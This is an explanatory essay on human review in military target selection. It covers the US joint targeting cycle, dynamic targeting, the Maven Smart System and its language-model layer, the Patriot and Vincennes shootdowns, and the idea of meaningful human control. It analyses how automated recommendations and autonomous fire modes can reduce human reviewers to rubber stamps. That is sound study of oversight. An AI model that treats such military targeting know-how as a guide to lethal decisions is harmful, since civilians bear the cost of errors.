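# Time for human review in military target selection, compared with real-time engagement

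## How a military target is chosen, approved and struck

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, prioritize the targets and match a weapon or other means to each one. Firing takes up very little of the process. Most of the work happens at desks, where people read intelligence reports, measure coordinates, estimate the damage a bomb would do to nearby buildings and move targets between lists. Software now does a growing share of this work.

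*Target selection* covers finding, nominating, checking and approving what a force may attack, before anyone releases a weapon against it. *Engagement* is the final decision and act of using a weapon against a particular target. An analyst may study a bunker months before a strike, while an air defence crew may have seconds to fire at an incoming missile. Much of the argument about software in targeting is about whether the extra time gives people real control over target selection or only an opportunity for it.

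### One target through six phases

The United States sets out its procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, a manual for operations that involve more than one service. The 2018 edition describes a "joint targeting cycle" of six phases. The U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026) and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) keep the same six phases, though the Air Force document refers to a newer edition, from September 2024, and some details may have changed. Staffs may run some phases at the same time or return to an earlier one. An invented target can illustrate the order. It consists of four long sheds behind a fence at the edge of a town. Lorries visit at night, and an analyst suspects that the enemy stores rockets there.

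In phase 1 of the targeting cycle, the joint force commander, the officer in charge of every service's forces in an operation, turns direction from the president and the secretary of defense into objectives and guidance. These set which kinds of target come first, how forces must identify them, what forces may do to them, and who may approve targets on the commander's behalf. Sheds used to store rockets are worth examining as a target if the commander wants to stop rocket attacks, but they should go no further in the cycle if no objective calls for striking them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, from 2021, treats as fundamental the principle that a target matters only so far as it enables something the adversary does that the commander needs to affect.

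In phase 2, target development, intelligence analysts and "targeteers" (staff specially trained in analysing targets) work out how the enemy's rocket force functions as a system of launchers, supply vehicles, fuel stores and roads, and how losing this store would affect it. They open an electronic folder on the sheds for intelligence, planning and legal information, and choose aimpoints, the exact coordinates a weapon should hit. In the next step, vetting, intelligence analysts check whether the information is accurate. Validation follows, to establish whether an attack would be lawful and would serve the commander's objectives. A target that passes goes onto the joint target list or, if an attack on it is subject to a condition such as a ban on cluster munitions, onto a restricted list.

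Analysts can stop the strike at this point if they find that the sheds house a school, for example. The sheds would then belong on the *no-strike list*, a list of protected places that forces must not attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give schools, hospitals, religious and cultural sites and the embassies of countries outside the war as examples, and stress that the no-strike list is not a target list. Staff are supposed to update it continuously, but it protects only the places someone has entered, and a building whose use has changed since it was last checked can be on the wrong list.

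A valid depot can also go unattacked because the force has limited resources. The air, land, sea and other components of the force each nominate targets for a coming period, and staff merge the nominations into one prioritised draft. The draft may hold more targets than the force has the means to attack, so a cut line marks roughly where the resources run out. The line is an estimate, so the force may still attack a target below it or leave one above it alone.

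In phase 3, a weapons planner, or "weaponeer", works out which part of the depot has to fail for the enemy to lose the use of it, which weapons could cause that, whether the force is free to use them there, and what else they would damage. Trained staff produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian property nearby. Any of these findings can halt the strike. The depot may lie in a country where the force has no authority to attack, or the estimate may exceed the limits for that region, in which case the decision passes from the commander to the secretary of defense or the president.

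Phase 4 is the commander's decision. Planners present the draft list, and the commander approves it, rejects it or approves it with changes. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how a force may attack. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, a March 2026 article on targeting at US Central Command, places that advice after the weaponeer's work and before the staff write the war plan. Intelligence agencies also get another chance to object, for instance because they would lose a source of information if the depot were destroyed.

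The commander, however, approves a list. The sheds may be one target among many, in which case the value of the approval depends on the folder for that target. Once the commander has approved the list, planners assign aircraft, munitions and sensors to its targets and send orders to the units.

In phase 5 the plan reaches the people who will carry it out. Targeteers in the flying unit review the data and brief the crew. If they want to change headquarters' choice of weapon, the U.S. Air Force requires them to have the change validated before the mission by the authority responsible for the engagement. Its 2021 doctrine also makes units responsible for the accuracy of the target information they receive, so a navigator who finds that the coordinates point to the wrong side of the road has a duty to report it. Meanwhile, operations staff check whether the depot still matters to the plan and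 whether its location is right, and they can redirect or cancel the mission.

Engagement comes at the end of this phase. The crew and the controllers who direct them keep checking the target's identity before and during the attack, and something new, such as a bus in the yard, can still change the decision. Once the crew releases an ordinary bomb, the strike can no longer be called off.

Phase 6, combat assessment, takes place after the strike, too late to prevent it. Analysts use video and other intelligence to judge whether the weapon hit, whether the enemy has lost the depot and what other damage the strike did. They may recommend a second attack, which somebody can still refuse. Their findings also go back to the commander, who may change the objectives and guidance for the next round of targeting.

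### Targets that turn up late

The sheds are a case of *deliberate targeting* because staff knew of them early enough to include them in a scheduled plan. *Dynamic targeting* is used during current operations for targets that are found, or that change, too late for the schedule. If a surveillance drone films a rocket launcher driving out of the gate this afternoon, the operations staff go through a shorter sequence, which the US services call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They detect the launcher, establish what and where it is, keep it in view, choose a weapon and obtain approval, attack, and check the result.

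The checks still apply in dynamic targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include validation, the no-strike list and the collateral damage estimate in the "target" step, and they apply the same general standards of intelligence work as in deliberate targeting. However, they accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they attack it. Dynamic targeting therefore includes both target selection and engagement in one short sequence.

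Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in timing. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to think of deliberate targeting as the kind for buildings and dynamic targeting as the kind for vehicles. A building becomes a dynamic target if the intelligence on it arrives today, and planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets. Some cases mix the two. For an "on-call" target, staff plan the attack in advance without fixing a time, and a crew carries it out when the target appears.

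### Software that advises and weapons that attack

A *decision support system* is software that gathers, filters, ranks or recommends information for a human who decides. An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Neither needs artificial intelligence. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) notes that armed forces have used computerised decision support for decades, and gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed by a fixed formula. Some definitions of autonomous weapons include landmines. Machine learning lets both kinds of system do more, because a program can now learn from examples to recognise a tank in a photograph, whereas earlier software followed rules that people wrote by hand.

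In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared the two kinds of system using a simpler cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing it. An autonomous weapon works only in the execution phase. People have already made a general decision, such as "attack radars of this type", and the weapon carries it out by attacking a particular radar.

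Militaries can use decision support in every phase, although Blanchard and Bruun regard its use in setting overall goals as still more an aspiration than a fact. In the execution phase, an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a person already marked as a target is at a given place.

Suppose a program mistakes a grain lorry for a rocket carrier. If the program steers an autonomous weapon, the weapon attacks the lorry unless something prevents it. If the program belongs to a decision support system, it marks the lorry as a rocket carrier on a screen, and harm follows only if a person believes the mark and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect. Before an autonomous weapon is used, designers and commanders limit its types of target, area and duration of operation, and they may keep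 a way to switch it off. With decision support, preventing harm depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard what they see.

Software that influences a strike only indirectly, through a human reviewer, may still have a large effect. The reviewer can protect a grain lorry wrongly flagged as a target only if they are able and willing to doubt the software's output, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that users can become passive approvers. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary even of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role, when it may also weaken it.

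Which of the two categories a weapon belongs to can also depend on its settings. The Patriot, a US air defence missile system, has a manual mode, in which a human operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. The hardware is the same in both modes, so whether a Patriot battery counts as an autonomous weapon at a given time depends on how its crew has set it and what their orders allow.

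Decision support also covers different kinds of system. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that critics of military AI often have one kind of system in mind and extend their criticism to others that it does not fit. A program that recognises faces, a platform that merges sensor data and a tool that nominates targets raise different problems. The best-known American system combines several such functions in one interface.

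### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI to the armed forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes Project Maven from the Maven Smart System. The project includes other work, such as models that recognise targets in images. The Maven Smart System is the software that draws on those models and many other feeds and shows users the results. The Joint Staff, the US combatant commands and NATO allies use it, and US forces relied on it to keep up the pace of their strikes in the 2026 war with Iran.

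Much of what Maven does is data fusion, which means combining information from different kinds of sources. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents come from systems whose formats often do not match, and analysts used to consult them one by one, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts them on a single map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, described the system to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay".

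In the next step, image detection, computer-vision models search satellite pictures and live drone video for the kinds of object they have learned to recognise, and a yellow box appears on the screen around each find. At the invented depot, such a model could pick out and count the lorries but could not show what was under the roof. The U.S. Air Force cautions that analysts often have to infer what a target does because nobody can observe it directly. Maven has other material for that inference. According to Defense One, it also generates possible targets by cross-referencing military databases with open sources, which may include social media. An error in a database can therefore carry over into the result even when the pictures are good.

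When a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other means of attack, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. This is pairing, the work that the weaponeer and the force planners do in phases 3 and 4, done here for a single target. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same job used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

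A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language, runs on top of these systems. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used this way. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the terms of use, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Defense One presents Claude as an add-on. Maven's data fusion predates any language model, and Claude helps the other parts work together and simplifies the operator's task, but does not recommend targets directly.

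CSIS describes a larger role for language models. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency for satellite and map intelligence, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop possible courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. The word "interface" understates this role, because an analyst who reads a summary of thousands of detections may never look at what it leaves out.

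Analysts are responsible for reviewing and validating the labels that the image models attach. A user then selects the target, selects the means of attack and orders the strike. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, as quoted in a study of these systems by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, US commanders distinguish between supporting and controlling the "kill chain", the military's name for the steps from detecting a target to destroying it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* is more guarded and says that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order.

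By these descriptions, Maven is a decision support system, because a person orders the strike. But the people reviewing a target confirm what the software displays. An analyst can reject a yellow box around a shed, but if the model has failed to mark the playground beside it, the analyst has to notice the playground unprompted.

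## Why choosing a target usually allows more time than firing at one

An analyst who doubts that the four sheds hold rockets can ask for a new satellite picture and look again tomorrow, which delays the commander by a day. The crew of a warship with a missile flying at it must also work out what the object is before using force on it, but they would lose their ship if they waited that long.

A decision can wait until one of three things happens. The target may leave or change, as when a launcher drives off or a family moves into an empty building. The plan may close, because staff have to send orders to the crews some time before the crews fly. Or a threat may do its harm. *Available time* is how long the decision can wait before the first of these. Reviewers do not get all of it, since somebody also has to collect the information, somebody has to choose a weapon and arrange its use, and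 the weapon has to reach the target. So:

> available time for review = the shortest of the three deadlines − (collection + planning + weapon flight)

The formula includes only deadlines that exist, and the sheds have no known date for moving. Work done after the deadline does not reduce the time for review, so flight time matters when a missile is coming in but not when the deadline is the moment the orders go out. When two jobs run at the same time, only the longer one counts. If the result is zero or less, nobody can review the target at that point, so people must have decided earlier, speed up another step, or let the target go.

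The time available is only an upper limit on the time spent on review. *Allotted time* is how long the organisation schedules for checking a target, and *used time* is how long a reviewer spends examining the evidence. A staff with two days available may schedule twenty minutes, and the reviewer may finish in two minutes.

### Three cases with numbers

The figures below are illustrative. Only the depot's deadline rests on a published number, the length of the US air planning cycle.

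| | Missile approaching a ship | Rocket launcher in the open | Depot in a scheduled plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest deadline | impact in 90 seconds | launcher leaves in 20 minutes | orders go out in 84 hours |
| Collection | 25 seconds | 6 minutes | 24 hours |
| Planning | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 24 hours |
| Weapon flight | 30 seconds | 4 minutes | after the deadline |
| Left for review | 25 seconds | 5 minutes | 36 hours |

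A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears on a ship's radar 27 kilometres away will reach the ship in about 90 seconds. If the captain has 25 of those seconds to decide whether to fire, that is enough to read a screen and perhaps ask one question. The captain has to fire sooner to leave time for a second shot in case the first misses, and if that uses up 20 of the 25 seconds, only five remain for the decision.

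The flight times of real missiles vary widely. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the flight time of Iran's shore-based Silkworm missile at "a matter of seconds" in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Ballistic missiles can take longer. Course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud and six to seven for its Al Hussein. Some armoured vehicles carry systems that defeat an incoming rocket-propelled grenade within milliseconds, which leaves no time for review, so the human decision comes when the crew switches the system on. The policy group ARI proposes a five-second minimum between a machine's recommendation and most lethal attacks, but its paper *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* exempts such systems.

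For the launcher, the U.S. Air Force says only that staff may have to complete targeting "in minutes". Suppose the launcher is going to fire in 12 minutes, not just leave. The threat is now the nearest deadline, and the other steps take three minutes too long, leaving no time for review. If the planners start while the sensors are still collecting, only the longer of those two jobs counts, which leaves two minutes for review. If an aircraft is also already circling nearby and needs one minute instead of four, that leaves five. The Air Force recommends both running the steps at the same time and keeping aircraft on call, though its purpose is a faster response. A commander can use the minutes saved for a better look or an earlier shot.

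The staff can also push the deadline back. If the launcher is not about to fire and a drone can follow it to its hiding place without losing it, they may have hours.

The depot's deadline comes from the *air tasking cycle*, the routine by which an air headquarters turns a commander's guidance into a flying order, usually covering 24 hours. Staff usually take 72 to 96 hours to develop each order, so they tend to have five in progress at once. They assess yesterday's strikes while crews fly today's order, write tomorrow's order, choose targets and weapons for the day after, and set the objectives for the day after that. The example assumes that the sheds enter at the start of a 96-hour cycle and that the order goes out 12 hours before the flying day begins.

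This deadline is much more flexible than a missile's. If the analysts still have doubts after 84 hours, staff can postpone the sheds to the next day's order, which raises the time left for review from 36 hours to 60. The length of the cycle reflects practical needs, such as having enough aircraft and crews ready, and a commander can change it. The cycle also doesn't limit how long anyone may study a target. US regional commands keep databases of targets for their contingency plans, and the Air Force wants targeting work to begin well before hostilities, so a folder on the sheds may be years old when the cycle starts.

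Firing tends to be hurried partly because it comes at the end of the process, after collection and planning have used up much of the time. It does not have to be hurried, since a crew that has doubts as it approaches a fixed depot can usually return without dropping its bombs. A decision has to be made in seconds when a threat is about to strike or a target is about to disappear, which is not the case for most of the buildings on a target list.

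### One minute in Kuwait

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base from a mission over Iraq. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a Royal Air Force board of inquiry found.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer with a code, but got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired.

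The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft. Waiting would have helped even if the crew had not thought any harder, because they would have had new evidence. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, in effect telling them to use less than the minute they had. Their training had also focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

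A minute also limits whom a crew can consult. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wide picture of the airspace. They also lacked one of the two sets of identification codes that could have marked the Tornado as friendly. The board counted both gaps among the causes. Someone with a day to spare could have acted on either, but a minute was too short.

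How much a Patriot crew has to do in that minute depends on the system's mode. In manual mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, calls the manual mode semi-automatic and describes the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. The difference matters most when time runs out before the crew has decided, because the system then holds fire in manual mode but fires in automatic mode.

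The Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit by mistake. The Patriot got the mode because it was available and might prove useful in some Cold War situations. But the Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. Hawley's early studies for the Army suggested that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army's first guidance was not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to take part in each step, and the Army was pleased with the results.

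Accounts differ on which mode the battery was in when it shot down the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. It also lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters. According to slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, people believed the 2003 shootdowns happened in automatic mode, and Hawley blames the Army's reliance on that mode. If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew had a minute to object to the launch, which gave them less control than a minute to decide whether to fire.

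Commanders then tried to add a pause. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. Some days later, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its interceptor destroyed a US Navy F-18. The built-in delay gave no protection because the officer, in a hurry, either did not know or did not remember what "ready" would set off.

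### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The captain himself decided to fire. According to the magazine Sojourners, 290 people were killed.

Department of Defense investigators reconstructed the timing from the ship's data tapes. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers, whose ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he made that decision. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles.

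Rogers had first meant to fire at 20 miles, but he waited because the ship had not detected the radar emissions he would have expected from a fighter. The aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute, so waiting gave him another minute and a half to two minutes.

The information Rogers received in that time got worse. His crew had already labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter because of a military identification signal that they received once and that may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Then a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing and the ship's system had recorded this correctly throughout. The officer who passed the report to Rogers could have checked the altitude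 on the console in front of him but did not. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

Reading a number off a screen takes a second or two. The Vincennes crew had ample time for that check but used none of it, so a shortage of time alone does not easily explain the mistake. The shortage probably contributed less directly. Two Navy medical specialists who joined the inquiry suggested that the petty officer, who was tired, stressed and convinced he was tracking an F-14, had perceived what fitted the attack he expected. The captain relied on large displays that could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on other people to read it out. His anti-air officer said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt men he knew to be reliable.

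The senior reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was low enough to attack whether it was rising or falling, and was still flying towards the ship without answering warnings. The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's own data alone. All of them were American officers judging other American officers, and a finding that the captain had less than a minute was convenient for their own armed forces. The altitude record is harder to dismiss because it counts against the crew.

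*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, cites the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to support a theory that flaws in how militaries buy systems and develop software contribute to such accidents. That seems right in these two cases. Engineers had decided what the Vincennes captain's screens could show, and what the Patriot would classify as a missile, before either crew came under pressure.

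### When choosing is as hurried as firing

Target selection loses its time advantage whenever a deadline moves close, even if the target cannot move. The U.S. Air Force's *Introduction to Targeting* (2019) gives the example of a bridge that a ground commander wants destroyed at a particular moment to trap enemy troops. Staff can plan that attack days ahead. But if the enemy moves faster than expected and is about to cross the bridge to attack, the commander may want an aircraft diverted to the bridge immediately.

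A force may watch a house for weeks and plan to attack it only if a certain person or piece of equipment arrives. It must then attack before that person or equipment leaves. Phone-tracking alerts that tie a listed person to an immediate strike create the same kind of deadline.

US forces call a target *time-sensitive* if the joint force commander has approved it as needing an immediate response, either because it is valuable and fleeting or because it endangers friendly forces. The U.S. Air Force says people also apply the label to targets that are merely important, such as an enemy headquarters that is not going to move, and warns that this can distort decisions about whether and how to strike. A headquarters labeled time-sensitive may get a hurried review even though nothing about the target requires one.

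Most hurried selection happens in *dynamic targeting*, through the six steps of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Each of them either uses up time or changes how much there is:

- In *find*, a sensor detects something that may be a target. Nobody may yet know how important or how urgent it is.
- In *fix*, staff confirm what it is and exactly where. They also estimate its "window of vulnerability", meaning how long they will be able to attack it, which is the target deadline in the formula.
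- In *track*, they keep it in view and update the estimate. If they lose it, they have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again, while the window goes on shrinking.
- In *target*, they check the no-strike list and other restrictions, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and get approval. This can be the longest step because so much has to happen in it.
- In *engage*, they confirm that the target is hostile and order the attack.
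- In *assess*, they find out what the attack did and whether to repeat it.

These are nominally the same checks as in deliberate targeting, but a check done in three minutes is unlikely to be as thorough as one that takes a day. The Air Force more or less concedes this in its own list of risks. Staff may give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, or use a weapon that is already overhead when another would suit the target better. Either can raise the danger to civilians. Commanders have to weigh these risks against losing the target or leaving their own troops exposed, and the Air Force tells them to decide beforehand how much risk they will accept.

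An armed drone can shorten the sequence further because the same aircraft can detect a target and attack it. Finding and fixing the target may happen almost together, and the last steps before the strike may not need lengthy coordination or approval. People outside the drone's crew could have used much of the time saved to raise objections.

How rushed a review is depends on what staff already know about the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the targets of dynamic targeting into unscheduled and unanticipated ones, and expect deliberate targeting to produce every target except the unanticipated ones. If the sheds are an unscheduled target, analysts may have vetted them last month, even though nobody chose them for today's order. Reviewers can then rely on days of earlier study and use the five minutes available this afternoon to check what has changed. For a launcher that nobody knew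 about, they have to fit every check into those five minutes.

### Weapons that select and attack in one step

An autonomous weapon, by design, leaves no time for a person to review a particular radar or vehicle between selection and engagement, even if the target would have stayed where it was for a week.

People still choose, but earlier and in more general terms, when they set limits on the weapon's target types, area and duration. They usually have as long for this as for any other planned mission, so an autonomous weapon can move human judgement from the hurried last seconds to a calmer period. But they judge a category, such as "radars of this type", without seeing the individual targets. Blanchard and Bruun point out that users make their legal assessments before activation, and that changing surroundings or a long mission can make those assessments obsolete before the weapon attacks.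 A short duration and a small area reduce that danger because less can change.

The people who wrote the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles made a similar choice, without a missile approaching them. They made the criteria very broad, basing them on the many such missiles available around the world. The Royal Air Force board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew in Kuwait had about a minute to notice the error that resulted from the broad criteria.

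## What meaningful human control requires and what extra time adds

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a crew at its consoles, but it lacked what is usually called *meaningful human control*. This means that the people involved have enough information, time, understanding and authority to determine the outcome, not just formally approve it.

### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British non-profit organisation, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" in the debate about autonomous weapons. In a paper for UN talks in Geneva, Article 36 (2016) based the phrase on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have real control.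 Article 36 concludes that people must have some control and that it must be more than nominal. It concedes that "meaningful" does not specify how much control is required, but thinks that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would not either.

Its own proposal has four elements. Users should be able to predict, rely on and understand the technology. They need accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings. They must exercise judgement at the right time and have a chance to intervene later. The commander and the people who produce and maintain the system must all be accountable.

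The phrase "individual attacks" also matters because the law of war requires people to judge each attack, which may include several strikes on several objects. Article 36 fears that forces with autonomous weapons will be tempted to define an attack so broadly that a commander approves a whole operation in one judgement. An operation can look lawful as a whole and still contain unlawful attacks. A commander who approves a long target list in one sitting runs a similar risk.

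Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) applies "meaningful human control" to both the selection and the engagement of targets. Selection has since become more important, because armed forces now use AI mostly in planning and targeting, before the use of force, according to the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026). The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses different wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues note in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026).

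In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to make the concept precise by setting two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the whole decision-making system, people and software together, responds to the facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The test is what would have happened if the facts had been different, an idea that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them, and the attack would have to change accordingly. Suppose the staff approve the four sheds as a rocket depot, and the sheds do hold rockets. The staff still fail the test if they would also have approved the sheds had they been a school. Santoni de Sio and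 van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but somebody then noticed that it was detecting snow in the background.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result. Similarly, people hold a drunk driver responsible for choosing to drink, even if the driver could not control the car at the moment of the crash. The condition can fail even when everyone means well, because the same person must have both kinds of understanding. For example, the programmers may know the limits of their software but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software.

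Neither condition makes an attack right. Under this account, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful control over it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, holds that humans, not machines, must obey that law and decide whether an attack is lawful. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), it asks that users of decision support be able to understand, challenge and disregard the output, and that they have "sufficient time and space" to deliberate. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that an output must never be the only basis for a legal assessment, and that somebody who attacks on the output alone is a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC wants separate, binding rules for autonomous weapons, including bans on unpredictable weapons and on those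 that target people.

These sources largely agree on five requirements. The table applies them to the suspected depot.

| Requirement | What it means for the sheds | What extra time can add |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Current evidence about the sheds and their surroundings | New pictures or a second source, although older evidence goes out of date |
| Understanding | The reviewer knows what the software can and cannot recognise | A chance to ask questions, but little help if the reviewer lacks training or nobody can explain the output |
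| Time | Long enough to examine the evidence and follow up a doubt | The time itself, if the staff allot it and the reviewer uses it |
| Authority to refuse | The reviewer can stop the sheds from going forward | No authority, though a refusal costs less if the sheds can wait a day |
| Accountability | Identifiable people answer for the approval | None, and a long process can make it harder to see who decided |

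A later deadline directly provides only one of the five requirements. A junior analyst could have a month to study the depot but no power to keep it off the target list. The captain of the Vincennes had the authority he needed but was given wrong information about the aircraft's altitude.

### The argument premise by premise

The case for thinking that people can control target selection more easily than engagement depends on four premises:

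1. Selection is usually less urgent than engagement.
2. Less urgency makes real scrutiny possible.
3. Scrutiny that is possible gets done.
4. Scrutiny done at selection still holds at the moment of attack.

People often rely on the third premise without stating it. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes a common assumption that errors in decision support are not critical because human reviewers will correct them. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Villar, 2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, which seems to imply that a human who authorises the strike is the main safeguard.

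The first premise is about frequency, so a count could refute it. If most strikes in a campaign hit targets found only minutes earlier, the premise would be false for that campaign. It also matters whether one counts strikes or civilian deaths. If a tenth of the strikes were hurried but caused half of the civilian deaths, the premise would be true but not very reassuring.

Researchers could test the second premise by giving reviewers target folders with known errors and varying the time they have. The premise fails if reviewers with an hour find no more errors than reviewers with a minute. It also fails if the available material doesn't contain the decisive fact. For example, studying the same satellite picture for another day will not show what is under a roof.

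The third premise, which is about what staff do, would be false if reviewers who had two days routinely approved folders in two minutes without checking the evidence. A short review alone is weak evidence of this, since some cases are easy. Approval of targets with obvious errors would be much stronger evidence.

The fourth premise can fail even if everyone does their job well. Analysts may correctly identify a depot in March, its owner may turn it into a clinic in May, and the force may bomb it in June. One such case does not refute a claim about what usually happens, but regular cases would. This premise is also in tension with the first, because choosing targets further ahead leaves more time to check them but also more time for them to change.

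Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a list of 1,000 targets includes 50 buildings that are not military. A careful check of the whole list would find 40 of them, but staff carefully check only half the list, so they find about 20 and miss 30. Ten more buildings stop having a military use before the attack, which leaves about 40 non-military buildings on the list. Another week helps only if staff use it to check more targets or check them better, and more buildings may change use during that week.

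The conclusion that selection is easier to control than real-time engagement is fairly modest. Staff who carefully check half their targets may still do better than a crew with 25 seconds, but that does not mean the selection is under meaningful human control.

### What the law requires of people who have time

The main legal rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military and not civilian or specially protected. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats the duty to verify as customary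 law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

What is feasible depends on the situation. When Algeria joined the treaty in 1989, it declared that "feasible" refers to the circumstances, information and means available at the time, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. Britain's military manual tells commanders to consider the urgency of the situation, among other factors. Time therefore affects how much the law requires. Staff with five minutes cannot order a new satellite picture of the sheds and wait for it, but staff with 36 hours can if a satellite is available. The law then requires them to make any check that has become feasible and would help to verify the target, so the third premise is a legal duty.

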